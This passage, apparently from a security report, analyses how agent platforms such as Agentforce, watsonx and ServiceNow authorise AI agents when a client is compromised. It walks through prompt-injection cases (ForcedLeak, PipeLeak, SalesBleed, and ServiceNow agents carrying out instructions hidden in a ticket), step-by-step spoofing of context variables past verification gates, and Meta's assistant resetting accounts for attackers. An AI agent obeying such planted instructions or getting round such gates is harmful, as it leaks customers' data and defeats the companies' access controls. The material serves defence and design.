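The agent never holds the Salesforce secret and can't request a token for a different employee. This is good protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Even if the model follows those instructions, Salesforce still applies the employee's limits. AWS acknowledges that its document search is weaker, because the agent's own code applies the department filter.

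However, token exchange doesn't automatically limit a session to the permissions that the agent and the employee share. AWS's instructions set the actor token to "None", so Salesforce applies the employee's permissions with no separate limit for the agent. In practice, this is the previous design with fewer login prompts. A company that wants the agent to do less than the employee has to add that limit elsewhere.

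Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, comes closer to the full design. In its "delegate mode", used for tasks such as requesting time off, the agent acts under a combination of the user's identity and its own. In Workday's example, a recruiting agent has a skill for creating job requisitions. If the company restricts the skill to recruiters, other employees can't use it, even if their own permissions would let them create a requisition. For background tasks, Workday has an "ambient mode", in which the agent uses only its own account. As in Copilot Studio, work without a user present needs an account that isn't the user's.

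### When the client holds many users' tokens

Delegation limits each session to one user's permissions, but a client may have many users. An attacker who holds tokens for a group of users *U* can do anything under the ceiling *C* that at least one of them may do, which is *C* ∩ ⋃*P*(*u*) over all *u* in *U*. As the group grows to include every user, this access expands to roughly what a shared account with the same ceiling would have provided.

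Suppose the retailer switches to delegation, so that each shopper's token opens only that shopper's record. If 8,000 people sign in through the portal before anyone notices the intrusion, the attacker can get 8,000 records. If the portal also stores long-lived tokens for 400,000 past visitors, the attacker can use those immediately. And if the portal can create a token for any shopper it names, the attacker can get all 2,000,000 records.

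The Drift, Klue and Composio attackers took many customers' tokens at once, so it didn't help much that each customer had a separate one.

The ability to create tokens needs more protection than the tokens themselves. In WorkOS's example, an agent's token expires after five minutes, and the agent can't renew it once the user's session has ended. But the software company's server creates these tokens with a WorkOS API key, and the same key creates the definitions that set agents' permission ceilings. An attacker who took over the server could apparently define an agent with a higher ceiling, or request an "autonomous" session that has no user. WorkOS intends the product for agents that a company builds and runs itself, where it may be reasonable to trust the server, but a company shouldn't give such a key to an outside partner.

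AWS's design has a related weakness. It allows for the possibility that the agent might be compromised, but it trusts the chat application in front of the agent, which receives every employee's token. An attacker who controlled that application could ask questions in each employee's name and pass every later check, because the tokens would be genuine. In AWS's demonstration, the application also uses a password-based login, so the attacker could probably collect passwords too.

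To get the full benefit of delegation, a company has to keep the login page and the creation of tokens out of the client's control. The client should receive only short-lived tokens, and only for people who are currently using it. An attacker would then have to wait for users to arrive and would lose each user's access soon after that user left. Binding tokens to a cryptographic key would also make stolen copies harder to use on another machine.

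### Agent identity in 2026

All these designs depend on knowing which program is calling. Salesforce addresses this with mandatory rules for third-party agents that use its APIs, last updated on 30 June 2026. Developers must not disguise a client's identity or chain agents together to hide where a request came from. Agents must not share their credentials and must access only the data their function needs. Where Salesforce offers an interface made for agents, they should use it instead of the general ones.

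These rules can help a company tell its legitimate clients apart, but they do little about a compromised client, which still has valid credentials. The preference for agent interfaces may also move more traffic onto the route this kind of attack would use.

Microsoft gives agents their own identities in Entra, its service for managing company accounts. It blocks agents from holding powerful permissions that cover a whole organisation, but lets them request access to a single user's mail or files with consent. But a tester at Compass Security (2026) found no limit on the roles that agent identities could receive in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Those roles include Owner, so an agent with its own identity can still have far too much access.

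In October 2026 Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which gives an agent authority for its current task and, under the organisation's policy, none that its user lacks. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described it as still in preview on 17 November. One day after Microsoft's announcement, AWS and the security firm Keyfactor published a design for agents that use MCP. In WorkOS's summary, the user signs a delegation to the agent, and the tool server acts only if this delegation fits both the user and the agent making the request. This could fix the problem of a client creating tokens for absent users, provided the client can't produce the users' signatures itself.

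WorkOS argues that the two announcements and its own product follow the same rule: both the user and the job should limit what an agent can do. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the documentation supports the comparison. The technical details are less uniform. RFC 8693 puts the user in a delegated token's main identity field and the agent in a separate actor field, while WorkOS does the reverse. A service that accepts both kinds of token has to know which convention applies, or it will log the agent's work as the user's.

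Alibaba Cloud divides agent permissions into inbound permissions, which control which clients may call an agent, and outbound permissions, which control which services the agent may use. A user's identity can limit what the agent does only if it is carried through both steps, and it can get lost between them. When an outside AI system calls a Salesforce agent through MCP, the MCP server logs in on behalf of the calling user. But the patterns guide also tells developers to pass the user's identity to the agent as an input to the call, and a compromised client could enter a different name in that input.

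## What a client can assert: messages and context values

A client can send an agent more than a user's name. It can write free text in a message or attach context variables, and an attacker who controls the client's code can put anything in either.

### How the two inputs reach the agent

The platform adds each client message to the prompt, the text the model reads, which also contains the agent's instructions and the earlier conversation. Many actions have parameters, which need values before the action can run. If the message contains an email address, the model may copy the address into a parameter of the action it has chosen.

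A context variable can enter the prompt too, but it can also reach an action without passing through the model. IBM documents both routes for watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for building agents. The platform puts a variable into the prompt only if the developer has listed it for that agent and referred to it by name in the agent's instructions, description or guidelines. But Python tools can read any variable the client has sent, and the platform can automatically fill in a tool's parameters from these variables. A value that never enters the prompt can therefore determine which record a tool opens.

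Agentforce has some variables that Salesforce predefines and others that each company adds. Salesforce's *Send Agent Variables with the Agent API* describes three kinds of control over them:

- **Timing.** A client can supply variables when it starts a session or sends a message, but many become read-only once the session has started. By default, the end user's language is the only predefined variable that a client can change later.
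- **Visibility.** If a company sets a custom variable's visibility to "internal", only the output of an action inside Salesforce can set its value. If the visibility is "external", a client can set it as well.
- **Inclusion in the prompt.** A setting called includeInPrompt determines whether the model receives the variable.

The timing rule does little to stop a compromised client, which can start a new session with a different value. Internal visibility is much stronger because the client can never set the value, but only custom variables have a visibility setting. The end user's identifier is a predefined variable, so a company whose actions use it to select records should test whether a client can choose it at the start of a session. Leaving a variable out of the prompt doesn't protect it, since an action may still use it.

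A variable can also contain instructions. Salesforce's sample request has a text variable called troubleshootingSteps, whose value is a list of steps to complete, starting with checking the username and password. If the company includes this variable in the prompt, a compromised client can replace the steps with its own, and the model may give them more weight than a customer's message because the agent's builder intended the model to follow the steps in that variable. Narrower types, such as a number, a date or a true-or-false value, leave no room for a sentence, but a client can still send a false value of the right type.

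### Someone else's email address

In one of Salesforce's examples, a client supplies someone's email address in a variable, and the agent looks up that person's call records. If the retailer built this for the delivery portal, the portal would send a logged-in shopper's email address in an external variable, and the agent would look up records of the retailer's phone calls with that shopper. The session would run under the agent's user, which can read everyone's call records.

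An attacker who has taken over the portal could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker changes the portal's code so that it sends an address from a list instead of the logged-in shopper's address. No shopper needs to be present.
2. The portal starts a session with its usual token. The platform accepts the token because it is genuine, and accepts the variable because clients may set it.
3. The portal sends its usual message, asking for the call records for that address.
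4. The agent chooses the lookup action, which is the right one for the request, and the action receives the substituted address.
5. The platform checks whether the running user may read the records. It may, so the agent returns another customer's calls.
6. The portal starts a new session with the next address on the list.

The portal normally sends the same message, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. The attacker needs some customers' email addresses, but these are rarely secret. The intruder in the Klue case took work emails in bulk.

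Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. For example, a website might put the invoice number in the web address of each invoice page. If the site checks only that visitors have logged in, a customer can change the number and see somebody else's invoice. The retailer's lookup has the same gap. It returns the call records for any email address the client sends, as long as the agent's user may access those records. It should also require that the address belongs to the person asking.

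The invoice site can easily add the missing check because it handled the login and can identify the visitor. The retailer can't, because the shopper logged in to the portal instead.

Passing the address as a variable helps against a dishonest shopper. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* warns that if an agent identifies users by email, someone could enter another person's address to get restricted information. If an honest portal supplies the address itself after checking the shopper's password, and the lookup uses only that variable, a shopper gains nothing by typing a different address into the chat. A compromised portal removes this protection.

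### Claims and evidence

A value the client supplies is an unverified claim until an action on the company's side has checked it against something the client can't fake and stored the result where the client can't change it.

For example, the retailer could add a verifying action that finds the account for the claimed email address and sends a one-time code to the address on file. The shopper types the code into the portal, which passes it on. If the code is correct, the action writes the customer's number into an internal variable. The call lookup takes the number from this variable and ignores any address in the messages.

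Salesforce recommends one-time codes or biometric checks before sensitive tasks such as profile updates. It also offers "action bindings", which feed one action's result directly into another action's input, so the model can't miscopy the customer number. Filter rules can hide a topic or action until verification succeeds.

With this design, a compromised portal can't look up customers at will, because the codes go to mailboxes it doesn't control. It can still misuse the sessions of shoppers who enter their codes. The design fails if the retailer delivers the codes through the portal, because the attacker could then read them.

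An internal variable can hold a value that the client chose, even though the client can't write to it directly. Suppose an action takes an email address from the client, finds the matching customer and stores the customer number in an internal variable, without sending a verification code. The client chose the address, so it also chose the number. To decide whether to trust a value, a developer has to trace it back to the first input and find the step that checked it.

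Under the rules for the Agent API, only variables with internal visibility are reserved for trusted system actions and protected from changes by the user. Salesforce's advice describes agent variables in general this way, which could mislead companies. A company that relies on this description and ticks "Allow value to be set by API" gives the client control of a value that the company may be treating as verified.

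### Signed context

A company can also protect a value by having a trusted server sign it. In watsonx Orchestrate, a developer can put values in the signed JWT that authenticates an embedded chat (a chat window inside a web page). IBM recommends this for values tied to identity, such as a user ID, role or permission level. Values that change during a conversation, such as the page the user is viewing, can be sent unsigned in the request body.

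If the same variable appears both in the signed JWT and as an unsigned value, the platform uses the signed value and ignores the unsigned one. Tools can't overwrite the signed value either. If the JWT gives a user's role as "shopper" and an attacker adds an unsigned variable giving it as "manager", the role stays "shopper". But if the developer left the role out of the JWT, the platform has only the unsigned value and will use "manager".

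A signature shows who signed a value and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have signed something false. IBM's design therefore protects well against someone tampering with the chat window in a browser, but it helps against a compromised client only if the client can't sign the values, as with delegated tokens.

Values that change create a further problem on IBM's platform, which keeps context for only one "run", in which the agent processes a single message. The client has to resend the values with the next message, including any that a tool has updated. If a verification tool sets an unsigned variable called "verified" to true, the client receives it with the reply and sends it back on the next turn. A compromised client could apparently send "true" without passing the check. To prevent this, the company would have to store the result itself or issue a new signed token.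 Agentforce's variables last for the whole session, so an internal one doesn't have to pass through the client.

IBM doesn't accept custom variables when people reach an agent through Slack or Microsoft Teams. The platform supplies a fixed set of read-only values from the channel, such as the sender's identifier. This is less flexible, but it gives a client much less to forge.

### Meta's account recovery tool

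In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by giving Meta's AI support assistant an email address that its system didn't check. The system had the same flaw as the retailer's lookup, although no compromised client was involved. The attackers chatted with the assistant directly, as ordinary users.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iran hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a virtual private network to appear to be near the target's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed the attacker to reset the password. A code sent to the address on file can be good evidence, but this one proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to the new address.

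Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the missing check. People locked out of their accounts could ask the tool to email them a password reset link, and the system sent it without verifying that the address they gave matched the one on the account. Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path".

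Meta's explanation is plausible, though the company has an interest in defending its AI. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots can be persuaded and tricked, as human support staff can. These attackers hardly needed trickery, because they asked for something the tool existed to do. A stricter model might have refused some of them, but it would also have had to handle requests from real owners who had lost access to their old mailboxes. Ordinary software can easily compare two email addresses, and it does so the same way every time.

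The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. SecurityWeek notes that the true total could be lower. Meta counted password resets on accounts that lacked two-factor authentication and that an intruder had probably entered, but the legitimate owners may have made some of those resets. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe from this method, since a new password wasn't enough to log in.

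On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had generated. It also made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms, but it announced no change to the model.

### Instructions planted in records

An outside system can also influence an agent without starting a session, by writing text into a company's records that the agent later reads while working for someone else. If the delivery portal can add notes to orders, an attacker could leave instructions in a note and wait for one of the retailer's employees to ask the agent about that order. The session would have the employee's genuine token and context variables, so checks on what the portal asserts in its own sessions wouldn't help.

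Security firms have demonstrated this kind of attack on Agentforce three times, all through Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves enquiries from a public web form as sales leads. The first was ForcedLeak, the flaw that Kovala's article mentions. Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could submit a form containing hidden instructions, and when an employee later asked the agent about the lead, the agent would carry out those instructions along with the employee's request.

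The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Noma found an expired domain on Salesforce's list of approved web domains. An attacker could have bought it cheaply and had the agent send customer contacts and sales details there. Salesforce secured the domain again and released patches to stop agents sending output to untrusted web addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw's severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10.

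These patches blocked one way to send data out but didn't stop agents from following instructions in a lead. In April 2026 the firm Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, in which the agent sent the stolen data by email instead. A single form submission could make the agent retrieve many leads, according to a longform.social copy of CSO Online's report, and Capsule found no limit on the volume.

Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about how serious this was. Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have a person approve the agent's actions. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, critics replied that requiring approval undermines the autonomy that makes agents useful. Approval probably would have stopped many of these emails, but an optional setting protects only the companies that turn it on. Salesforce seems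 to have accepted part of the criticism, since it later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when agents send email, according to Claw Times.

When Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, Salesforce hadn't published an advisory or given the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. A similar flaw that Capsule had found in Microsoft's Copilot Studio did receive a CVE number and a severity score of 7.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*. Companies that track only numbered flaws could easily have missed PipeLeak.

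The third demonstration, SalesBleed, got around the control on web addresses that Salesforce had tightened after ForcedLeak. According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), Zenity Labs again hid instructions in a lead form, and the agent leaked data through DNS, the system computers use to look up website names. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August. Zenity requested only company names and deal sizes, but its researchers noted that they could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, including accounts and contacts in a typical deployment.

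## How a message becomes an action, and how topics limit it

A compromised client can send any message, but the response depends on which actions the agent has and how the model selects among them.

### From message to reply

Suppose a shopper asks the delivery portal where a parcel is, and types in the parcel number and a postcode. The portal passes the message to the retailer's agent. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage Agentforce at Salesforce, describe what happens next on that platform:

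1. The model reads the names and descriptions of the agent's topics, together with the conversation so far, and picks the topic that best matches the message. Here it should pick order management. A hidden "Off Topic" topic, which has no actions, catches messages that match nothing else.
2. The platform runs any steps that the builder has scripted for that topic. It then sends the model the topic's instructions, the available actions and the conversation history.
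3. The model decides whether to run an action, ask the shopper for more details or answer at once. It chooses between actions by their descriptions.
4. The model fills in the action's parameters, here by copying the parcel number and postcode from the message. The builder can instead tie a parameter to a variable, so that the model has no say in its value.
5. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result. The model may then choose another action. This loop continues until the model judges the request complete, finds no suitable action or reaches a limit on model calls.
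6. The platform checks the draft reply against the action's results and the topic's instructions, then sends it to the portal.

The final check can catch invented answers, but it does little against data theft. If a permitted action retrieves another customer's phone number, a reply that includes it is accurate and matches the action's result.

Salesforce renamed topics "subagents" without changing how they work. At the same time, it renamed the step that picks one from the Topic Selector to the Agent Router. Agent Script, the language builders can now use to define agents, still has a "topic" keyword, but Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* marks it as deprecated.

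The model chooses a topic for each message, so a client isn't confined to one. The portal can send a message about a parcel and then one about changing an address, and the agent will switch to whichever topic fits. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the sets of records that each topic's actions can access, the agent can access *T* = *T*₁ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₙ. Sorting the same twenty actions into more topics leaves *T* unchanged. To shrink *T*, the builder has to remove an action, narrow it, or attach a condition that the client can't meet.

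### Removing an action or forbidding it

Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* describes topics as guardrails. In its example, an agent for order management answers questions about order status and returns but avoids unrelated jobs such as scheduling installations. If none of the agent's topics contains an action for scheduling installations, the model can't schedule one, no matter how the client words the request.

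An instruction gives much weaker protection, because the model may use an available action even when its instructions forbid it. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* warns that the model can call any available action, even without an instruction to do so, and that customers might persuade it to run features they aren't allowed to use.

Salesforce's *Legacy Guide*, which covers the older tool for building agents, has a sample topic for resetting passwords. The topic's text tells the agent that it can't access account details beyond those needed for verification, but that sentence is only part of the prompt. The sample's short list of actions, which verify a customer's identity and send a reset email, is better protection.

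How often models misuse their tools varies greatly between tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in two settings. On average, 90.55% succeeded when the agent chose one step at a time, and 79.05% when it planned first. In a much smaller test later that year, a newer model followed none of 20 planted instructions. A company that removes an action from its agent doesn't need to know how often its model would misuse that action.

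### Broad and narrow actions

The retailer could answer the shopper's question with either of two actions. "Query records" takes a description of the records wanted and returns any matching records the running user is allowed to read. "Parcel status" takes a parcel number and a postcode, and returns one status if they match.

With "query records", an attacker who controls the portal could ask for any of the 2,000,000 customer records. With "parcel status", the attacker needs a matching number and postcode. The delivery company already has both for the 50,000 parcels it is carrying and can look up their status, so the agent gives the attacker nothing new. For any other parcel, the attacker would have to guess. If the country has 30,000 postcodes, finding the right one would take about 15,000 guesses on average, or roughly 42 hours per parcel at ten seconds a guess. The action could also lock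 a parcel number after a few wrong postcodes.

The form of an action also affects how easily a company can restrict it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare a tool that sends a stated amount of money to a stated recipient with one that runs any Python program. Software can easily check an amount and a recipient, but to judge a program it would have to work out what the program does. A query action that accepts free-form conditions is also hard to check, though less so than a program.

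The action's own code has to check the postcode. If the action needs only a parcel number, and the model is merely instructed to ask for the postcode first, a client may be able to persuade the model to skip the question. Kovala recommends putting critical rules in Flow, Salesforce's tool for automating a series of steps, or Apex, its programming language.

Code can still go wrong if it doesn't verify its inputs. The *Legacy Guide* includes a sample refund action in Apex that is meant to reject orders more than 30 days old. The action receives the order date as an input instead of looking it up. If the model takes that date from the conversation, a client can describe an old order as a recent one.

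Kovala warns of "scope sprawl", in which a company keeps adding topics and actions to a narrow agent that works well. Millstone and Akidau (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, propose a control outside the agent for this problem. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and each agent's policy can only reduce it. Even if an administrator added a broad action to the portal's agent, the agent could not exceed the owner's limit.

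### Which gates are deterministic

Agentforce's filters can hide a topic or action until a customer is verified, but Kovala and Salesforce give conflicting descriptions of how reliable they are. Kovala says the filters "rely on non-deterministic reasoning", which would mean the same input could produce different results. Salesforce calls them "conditional logic expressions".

The technical documentation supports Salesforce's description. According to the *Legacy Guide*, filters in the older builder work at system level and remove a topic or action completely. In the newer builder, generally available since February 2026, the person creating the agent writes an "available when" condition. If the condition is false, the platform leaves the action off the list it sends to the model. Salesforce calls this "a hard platform-level gate". The model doesn't evaluate the condition, so a persuasive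 message can't change the outcome.

Kovala's warning does apply to the steps around the filter, several of which depend on the model.

| Step | What decides | What a compromised client controls |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a topic | Usually the model | The message |
| Showing or hiding an action | Code | The variable in the condition, if clients may set it |
| Picking an available action | The model | The message |
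| Filling in parameters | The model, or code if the builder ties them to variables | Any value that comes from the message or a client-set variable |
| Applying rules inside a Flow or Apex action | Code, unless the action itself calls a model | Any input the code doesn't verify |

In a sample app for a fictional resort, Salesforce (2025) requires customers to be verified before the agent can make a booking. An action called Verify Customer sets a true-or-false variable, and a filter hides the booking action until the variable is true. The sample also instructs the model to check whether the customer is verified before doing anything else, which may make the conversation run more smoothly, but the filter enforces the requirement.

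The gate fails if the wrong party can set its variable. Agent Script has a tool that lets the model save details from the conversation, such as an order number. If the model could also use this tool to mark the customer as verified, a false claim in a message might open the gate. Salesforce advises builders never to let the model set a gate variable.

It is even easier to open a gate that depends on a variable the client may set. Custom variables are internal unless the builder changes them, according to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*. If the retailer makes its "verified" variable external, this happens:

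1. The compromised portal starts a session and sends "verified" with the value true.
2. The platform accepts the value, because the retailer has allowed clients to set it.
3. The filter checks the variable, finds that it is true and makes the account lookup available.
4. The portal asks for a customer's details, and the model chooses the lookup.

Even when the filter and the model work as designed, a builder can expose restricted actions by letting clients set the variable that controls access to them. Two separate Salesforce samples show how this could happen. In one, an external variable, which clients can set, records the current step of an interview. In the other, from Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, an administrator's override becomes available when the variable "user_role" equals "admin". Neither sample creates this flaw by itself, but if a builder made "user_role" external,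 any client could set it to "admin" and get access to the override.

A condition can also check the wrong thing. In Salesforce's bank-transfer example, the transfer action stays hidden until code has confirmed that the account details are present, the amount is valid and within the limit, and the balance is sufficient. None of these checks establishes that the source account belongs to the person asking, so a compromised client could transfer money from somebody else's account unless the transfer action itself checked ownership.

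An open gate stays open after the action runs, so a client can repeat the action until something closes the gate. Salesforce suggests resetting the gate's variable after use because the model may otherwise get stuck in a loop. Builders can place checks in a block that runs after the model has finished, but the platform skips this block if an action displays its output directly, so authentication checks belong in the block that runs before the model sees any actions.

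Code can't easily enforce every rule. *TACT-Bench* (2026) adapts two defences for a simulated retail agent, one using code and the other a second model. The code checks the proposed parameters, the database and earlier results, so it can miss a violation that appears only in the dialogue. The second model is also given the dialogue, but if its check fails with an error, the call goes ahead. Code is better for deciding which customer's record a session may open, since the answer shouldn't depend on how the conversation went.

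### Measured effects of restricting tools

Researchers have measured what happens when a model sees fewer tools, mostly in tests of prompt injection, in which the user is honest.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of this type, with tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. One defence, a "tool filter", reduced attack success to 7.5%. Before the agent starts work, a model picks the tools the user's task needs, and the agent can use only those.

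In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) rescored the published runs on 76 of the benchmark's 97 tasks. The filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, so on these figures the filter did not reduce task completion.

However, *PromptArmor* (2025) reports a much greater loss of usefulness. With a tool filter, only 0.79% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 18.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 56.1% in Shavit's rescoring. The attack success rate alone can therefore be misleading, because an agent without the tools it needs is hard to misuse but also of little use to customers.

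Shavit also tested progressively tighter limits. A model read each request and listed the tools the request should need, on average 4.1 of the 11 to 28 available. Code then checked the agent's calls against the list. Calls outside the limits were either blocked or flagged for review.

| Limit | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks with a blocked call | Honest tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
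|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Listed tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Listed tools, with limits on parameters | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| The same, in a fixed order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The tool list provided most of the protection. Limits on parameters roughly halved the remaining attacks without blocking more legitimate tasks, although they sent many more of those tasks to review. Requiring a fixed order of steps added little protection and nearly doubled the number of blocked tasks.

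These percentages come from replaying old runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, on the assumption that an agent doesn't look for another route after a block. They therefore describe protection for a model that was easier to fool than the newer GPT-5.2. When Shavit tried the attack live on GPT-5.2 with no defence in place, the attack failed in all 20 runs.

Shavit recovered some of the lost tasks by leaving reads of the user's own data unchecked. Together with the limits on parameters, this reduced blocked tasks from 16.2% to 8.8% without increasing the number of successful attacks. The reasoning is that a read does no harm unless the agent then changes or sends something, which is true if the reply goes to an honest user. If the client is compromised, the reply goes to the attacker, so the read alone may be enough to steal the data.

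Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, so the model's resistance plays no part, and tested whether the agent's limits would still let the attacker succeed. On 949 AgentDojo attacks, a list of permitted tools stopped 82.7% to 86.8%, depending on which model wrote the list. Their own system, Sapien, which also limits parameters and takes earlier steps into account, stopped 93.2% to 95.2%. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than with no limits.

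The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the researchers designed attacks around tools that the tasks needed. The tool list stopped 32.4% of 212 attacks, and Sapien stopped 64.6%. The retailer has a similar problem on its website. Shoppers need the lookup and address-change actions that an attacker would want, so the retailer has to narrow those actions because it can't remove them.

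In all these designs, a model decides which tools to allow by reading the user's request. A compromised client writes that request, so an attacker can ask for a task that needs the tool they want to use. Sapien assumes that the request comes from the user. Shavit simulated a different person taking over partway through a session, and the check detected this no better than chance, because each new request produced its own list of permitted tools. Topics that the company fixes in advance don't have this weakness, but these experiments don't test them.

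*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a hostile client because its tests of fixed rules include direct attacks, in which the hostile instruction comes through the user's side of the conversation. The rules let the agent read only public data and the customer's own records, and barred it from changing anything. Across five Qwen models, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on honest tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

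Much of that loss probably came from the ban on changes. Success on honest telecom tasks, which don't require changes, stayed the same. A portal that only reads a parcel's status might therefore lose very little under such rules, but a general support agent would be unable to do much of its job.

### How many topics

Kovala advises companies to "limit agents to five or fewer topics". Kharrat and van Leuken suggest no more than ten topics, with no more than ten actions in each, and call both numbers rules of thumb. They think how much the descriptions differ in meaning matters more, but they know of no numerical measure for this. Neither article cites an experiment to support these numbers.

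Research supports the general idea that models choose better from short, distinct lists. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compared a fixed list of five tools with shorter lists that varied by request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the shorter lists and 87.1% from the fixed one. The gap was wider on harder requests, where the right tool was present but not ranked first (76.8% against 60.9%). *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that accuracy declines past certain thresholds, mainly because the options are easy to confuse.

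These findings are about accidental mistakes. A limit of five topics may stop an agent from confusing a return with an exchange, but it doesn't limit what a hostile client can reach. An agent with one topic and a "query records" action can expose far more than an agent with twelve topics that each contain one narrow lookup. For security, a company should count the records that the actions can access.

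### Agents that call other agents

A short list of actions understates an agent's reach if one of those actions can hand work to another agent. The first agent's reach then includes whatever the second can do for it, along with any agents the second can call.

The same problem can arise inside a single agent. In Salesforce's filter example, the router sends customers to the order management topic only after they are verified. Because the condition is on the router's link, a session could apparently skip verification if another topic had an unconditional link to order management. It is safer to put the condition on the sensitive action as well.

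ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT requests and other internal work, lets its Now Assist agents find each other automatically. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed how this could undo the separation between the agents. AppOmni's work led to AgentGuard, a product for detecting such attacks, which AppOmni (2025) announced on 19 November.

Agents could call each other if the underlying model supported discovery, they belonged to the same team, and they were marked as discoverable. ServiceNow's defaults met all three conditions. ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team when a company deployed them to the same chat channel. Costello found that administrators often didn't realise this.

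Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and update records in a large family of tables. The attack went as follows:

1. A user who could create tickets, but couldn't read other people's, wrote a ticket containing hidden instructions. They told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
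2. An administrator asked the sorting agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent couldn't copy records, so the platform found the record-management agent and gave it the job.
4. That agent ran with the administrator's permissions. It read the restricted ticket and copied the contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

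This attack used planted text, and AppOmni did not test a compromised client. But a compromised client that can send messages to the harmless agent might be able to request the same hand-off directly. Whether the client got the data would depend on the permissions of the session's user.

AppOmni recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs, and human approval for powerful tools. The retailer could apply the same idea to its clients by giving the delivery portal its own agent. This agent would have one topic and the "parcel status" action, and no link to the website's agent. An attacker who took over the portal could then not use its agent to change addresses or look up customers.

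Separate agents take more work to maintain, and they help only if each client can use only its own agent. A compromised portal could try naming the website's agent instead of its own when it starts a session, so the retailer should test that the platform rejects the request.

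## A complete case: the 2025 ServiceNow flaw

In October 2025 Aaron Costello found a way to create an administrator account on another company's ServiceNow system without a login there, using only the email address of an existing administrator. The attack went through the interface that ServiceNow provides for outside chat programs to an AI agent, which wrote the new account into the database. Costello's firm, AppOmni, named the flaw BodySnatcher. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's public record, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

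BodySnatcher was a researcher's demonstration, not a known attack on a company. But it shows an outsider using a trusted client's credential to give instructions to a company's agent, a step that was missing from the Drift, Klue, Vercel, Composio and LiteLLM incidents.

AppOmni sells security products for ServiceNow and similar platforms, so it has a commercial interest in calling this flaw "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The flaw's existence is not in dispute. ServiceNow fixed it and credited Costello, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* attributes the 9.3 score to ServiceNow.

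### How chat programs connect

Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's older chatbot. It works out what a user wants and starts a matching topic, the product's term for a fixed workflow such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. A topic can follow only the paths its developer defined. Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, gives this as the reason people have long considered Virtual Agent fairly low risk.

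The Virtual Agent API lets employees use these topics from Slack, Microsoft Teams and other outside programs. All the programs call the same web address, and each request names a channel, which ServiceNow uses to find the right "provider". A provider is a record of how to authenticate one kind of program and read its messages. It can use a fixed secret to authenticate the program, and "auto-linking" to match the person using the program to a ServiceNow account. The conversation then runs with that account's permissions.

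ServiceNow later added providers for AI agents, so that other companies' agents could work with its own. Costello found serious weaknesses in how these providers authenticated clients and identified users.

### From an email address to an administrator

The new providers had the same secret on every customer's system, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could contact the Virtual Agent API of any customer that had the providers active. The secret alone gave no special permissions, because the platform still treated the caller as unknown.

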